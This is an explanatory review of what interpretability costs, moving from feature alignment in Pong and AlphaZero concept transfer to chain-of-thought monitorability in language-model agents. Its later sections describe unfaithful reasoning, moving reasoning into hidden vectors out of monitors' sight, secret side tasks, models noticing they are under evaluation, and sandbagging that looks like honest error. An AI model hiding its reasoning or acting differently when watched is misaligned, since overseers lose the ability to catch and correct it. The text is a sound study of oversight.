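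Suppose a person playing Pong thinks only about the distance from the paddle to the ball. A machine given the heights of both objects can subtract them to get that distance, so its error is zero and its score is −2λ. A machine given the raw screen has 100,800 numbers, so its score is far lower whatever its error.

Measured on ordinary games, a machine that tracked the opponent's height would score almost as well as one that tracked the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the two, so a rescaled version of the opponent's height would leave only 0.8% of the variation in the ball's height unexplained. The definition covers all situations, including games with an invisible opponent, but a researcher can only measure a sample. The sample therefore needs cases where features that usually move together move separately.

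A perfect score would not have prevented the Pong error either, because that agent's object list included the ball. The formula measures which features are available, but oversight also depends on how the policy uses them.

Researchers also can't observe a person's features directly. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes how they usually work around this. They measure both systems, infer a representation from each set of measurements and compute a score from the two representations. Bobu and colleagues found few robotics studies that had measured alignment at all. In one, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the teaching was noisy. They conclude that better alignment always requires more human effort.

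Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems need an interface of symbols that people understand, for giving explanations and taking advice, whether or not the systems reason with symbols internally. A network with such an interface could still act on raw observations, so there need be no feature loss. But the symbols, like other explanations added afterwards, may not match what the network is doing. The paper is a proposal for research and does not present a tested system.

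### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People and machines can come to share some features without one teaching the other. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself and was never shown a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts still correspond to patterns inside its network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a weighted sum of the network's internal values that was higher throughout the preferred one. They favoured sums with few non-zero weights, and treated each sum as a candidate concept.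 Two filters followed:

- **Teachability.** An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero studied positions that illustrated the concept. It had to improve on new positions of the same kind, and by more than it did after studying random positions. The researchers also required that this student had at first chosen AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

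Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters. The novelty filter is only a proxy, since players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work.

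Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

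Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Their standard error of 0.12 would make that strong evidence, but the rises and falls imply a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. A simple test that counts only the eight rises and two falls gives p = 0.11, meaning chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

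The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept. They used random positions to control for general learning in the student networks, and could have done the same with people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with such controls, where some learners get useful explanations, some get placebo explanations and some get none.

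At most, the study suggests that very strong players can come to choose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing a few examples. It does not show that they learned the particular concepts. The concepts have no names, and Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear what the examples of one concept have in common. Seeing examples may be enough to help a player, but someone overseeing a policy needs to be able to say what a feature means and when not to rely on it.

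### One word, two meanings

The same word may refer to different features for a person and a machine. A robot's "laptop" feature may track a vase, and leakage can add information to a concept's value that its name doesn't suggest.

One safeguard is to define the word by a rule before looking for it in the network. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does this for 172 chess concepts, such as which player controls a given square. A program computes a yes or no for each concept from the current board, so the meaning of the word is not in dispute. People can't write such a rule for "comfort", and writing one would be difficult for many features of the physical world.

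Another test is to change the setting and see whether the word still fits. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a network rated 2,750 at standard chess, which is grandmaster level. Its play falls closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Concepts that seem to match human ones may therefore depend on the positions being familiar. The paper notes that Schut and colleagues looked only at standard positions.

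Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts, so they propose inventing new words instead of starting with existing ones. The new words should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. Their first examples were a word that controls the length of a language model's answers and one that makes the answers more varied.

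Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, explain how to add a new word for a concept to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. They add a list for the new word and adjust only those numbers, using examples of the concept. The rest of the model stays the same, so the new word should not reduce performance when nobody uses it. The method worked for concepts including flattery and incorrect answers.

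The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. It described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they replaced the word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the description had the same effect. They call this test plug-in evaluation.

Some descriptions that passed plug-in evaluation did not help people. Hewitt and colleagues found "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to a human reader but make the model behave in similar ways. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description works on the model, but not that a person understands it. A second test could check understanding by having people read the description and predict what the model will do when someone uses the new word.

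## What does interpretability cost in language-model agents?

A language-model agent can write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it acts, often called a chain of thought. An agent booking a hotel might write that the client wants to walk to a conference, compare three hotels by distance and price, and book the second. Its overseers already understand the words, so the text could serve as a shared representation without anyone choosing a list of features, labelling concepts or teaching missing ones. The language model chooses each action itself, unlike the coding agents described earlier, which write a program that makes the decisions.

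Unlike in a concept bottleneck, however, nothing forces the action to depend only on the text:

```
text = g(s)    action = f(s, text)
```

The agent still has the whole observation *s* when it acts, and it can process *s* in ways that never appear in the text. This works like the residual that Zabounidis and colleagues added to their robots' concepts, but it can carry far more information.

### Legibility and faithfulness

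Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the action. Suppose the hotel agent always books the first hotel in the search results and then writes a paragraph about walking distance. The paragraph is legible but unfaithful. Nobody could tell this from one booking, but changing the order of the results would reveal it, because the agent would book a different hotel and never mention the order. Reordering the results resembles hiding the opponent in Pong, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls this kind of test an intervention evaluation.

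In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate reasoning for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Leading models of the time scored high on both, but neither measure guarantees faithfulness. A reader might well choose the same hotel from the hotel agent's paragraph, so the paragraph could have full coverage without being faithful.

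Researchers therefore often measure monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines this as how well we can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is usually a second language model. One score multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

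### The legibility tax

Writing out its reasoning in readable text usually makes a language model more accurate. Interpretability and performance conflict when training rewards only the final answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer.

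OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid made nearly twice as many errors on a highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. They had the most trouble with problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to write solutions that a weaker model could check:

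1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the game repeats.

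People judged the final helpful solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before any of this training. But the method achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the method and 80% for training for correctness alone. The result also depended on the verifier's size. The main verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. With one ten times smaller than the main verifier, they were neither accurate nor easy to read.

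Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because their model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs by training one model only to solve problems, then training another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. They rewarded the second model for keeping the solver's answer.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
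| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The first two rows differ by about one problem on a test of 1,024. If the translations are as legible as intended, most of the tax was search loss, because checkable solutions with the right answers existed but the ordinary game didn't find them. But Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also note that their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of that game's low score.

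Oversight also requires more than a translator provides. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even by a different route. That is enough in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found the answer. But when an agent deletes a file, the overseer wants to know why, and a persuasive justification written afterwards may have nothing to do with the reason.

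### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A language model produces each word, or part of a word, by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Suppose the stack has 100 layers. A calculation that needs more than 100 sequential steps can't fit into one pass, so it has to continue through the words the model has already written. Writing 1,000 words allows up to 100,000 steps, but no more than 100 in a row can happen without passing through the written text. Written reasoning can therefore help show how a model does a hard task, though nothing guarantees that it is a faithful account.

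A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends the vectors through some of its layers repeatedly before producing the next word. Four passes through all 100 layers would raise the limit on hidden steps from 100 to 400. The model could then do more thinking per word, but people could read less of it.

Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI had used this design in GPT-6 Astra, which alarmed safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. If more looping would have improved the model, OpenAI chose to give up some performance for readable reasoning. How much is unclear, and measuring it would require training two versions of the model that differed only in the amount of looping.

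Raschka, who writes about model design, points out that looping does not suppress written reasoning. It may move some reasoning out of the text by letting a model write fewer intermediate steps, but making the model larger may do the same.

Estimates of what models can do without written reasoning support this concern. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year. UK AISI's more recent tests used maths problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes without written working, compared with a previous limit of about 6 minutes among tested models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken about 2.7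 years, although the two studies used different tasks.

These results measure how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, not how much better they would perform if nobody needed to read it. They suggest that written reasoning will be less informative on moderately difficult tasks. Developers can recover some of that information by paying for more computing. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically more monitorable, so a developer might use a smaller model that has to write more to reach the same answer. The answers could be just as accurate but take longer and cost more.

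### Making the network itself simpler

Even when a model's text is readable, its network remains opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the network easier to read by forcing most of its weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron interacts with only a few others. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

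The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They removed neurons and other components by freezing each at its average value, and kept only those needed to reach a target accuracy. They measured interpretability by the number of connections left. When a sparse model and an ordinary one were equally good at predicting code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

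With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made its predictions worse. Making the model wider improved the whole trade-off curve. With the same number of non-zero weights, wider models predicted better and had smaller circuits. A million connections spread over 10,000 neurons average 100 per neuron, while the same million spread over 40,000 average only 25. The wider model also has more ways to arrange its connections, including every arrangement available to the narrower one. In the terms used for trees and programs, extra width reduces form loss.

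Interpretability then requires more computing. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the same two obstacles.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and worked through their circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded its type, and a later part of the network copied that type to the end of the string.

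Another circuit determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal. When the researchers tested longer lists, the model failed on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. As with the Pong tree, reading the mechanism helped people find an error that they could confirm by changing the input.

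Gao and colleagues also began training sparse models to match the internal calculations of an existing ordinary model. This could avoid the loss of performance, because the ordinary model would still make the decisions, but the sparse model would then be only an after-the-fact explanation.

### What written reasoning reveals now

Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal much more than watching its actions. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent testing organisation METR, agents had secret side tasks alongside their main ones. When monitors could also read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of side tasks they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The increase was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often from its actions.

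OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra for most text lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long.

The gap did not close on two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions that included a patient's opinion. OpenAI found that the change it had introduced shifted Astra's answers, while the written reasoning gave a seemingly independent justification. The reasoning was therefore less faithful, and longer text did not fix this. However, the final answers on the health test showed the influence more openly, and monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra overall.

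OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this much control could, in principle, write reasoning that misleads a reader. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could keep its reasoning out of the text when a task required written reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in the model's design did not cause the increase in control.

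Less informative reasoning makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the reasoning, so Astra's less informative reasoning could account for some of the difference. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since Astra also caused fewer unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces (3.4% of cases, against 18.8% for Sol).

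Evaluators can also use a model's written reasoning to detect when a test is unreliable. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model mentioned being under evaluation in its reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence that the model was safe. 凤凰网科技 reports that in a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Without the written reasoning, the evaluators might have accepted good behaviour in these tests as evidence of safety.

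The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to the same news report. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

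### Is readable reasoning worth paying for?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is worth preserving. They accept that reading this reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as will every other known method of oversight, but it can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. Training choices could easily destroy this advantage, so they ask developers to consider how each choice affects monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar case in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends making monitorability a key measure when deciding how to develop and release models, and warns that commercial pressure could lead to the loss of this ability to monitor reasoning.

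The opposing view is that the text is too unreliable to depend on, so developers should not give up much performance for it. Astra's health answers support this view, because the text gave a plausible reason but left out an influence on the answer. The risk is greatest when the actions look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. For example, an agent that deliberately does poor research may act just like one that makes honest mistakes.

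The evidence supports giving up some performance to keep an agent's reasoning readable more strongly than it supports relying on that reasoning. Incriminating text is useful even if many bad actions leave none, but an action can still be harmful when the text looks innocent, so such text is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 60% of those and never raises a false alarm. The share of harmful actions among those it clears falls only from 1% to about 0.4%. That reduction may be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that a cleared action is safe.

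How much performance to give up for readable reasoning also depends on the other ways to oversee a model. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) lists written reasoning as one of five sources of information for overseers, alongside a model's behaviour, internal activity, memory and training for honesty. OpenAI says it is investigating monitors that read internal activity. It also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It still released Astra, mainly because the model respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor in other tests. UK AISI considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
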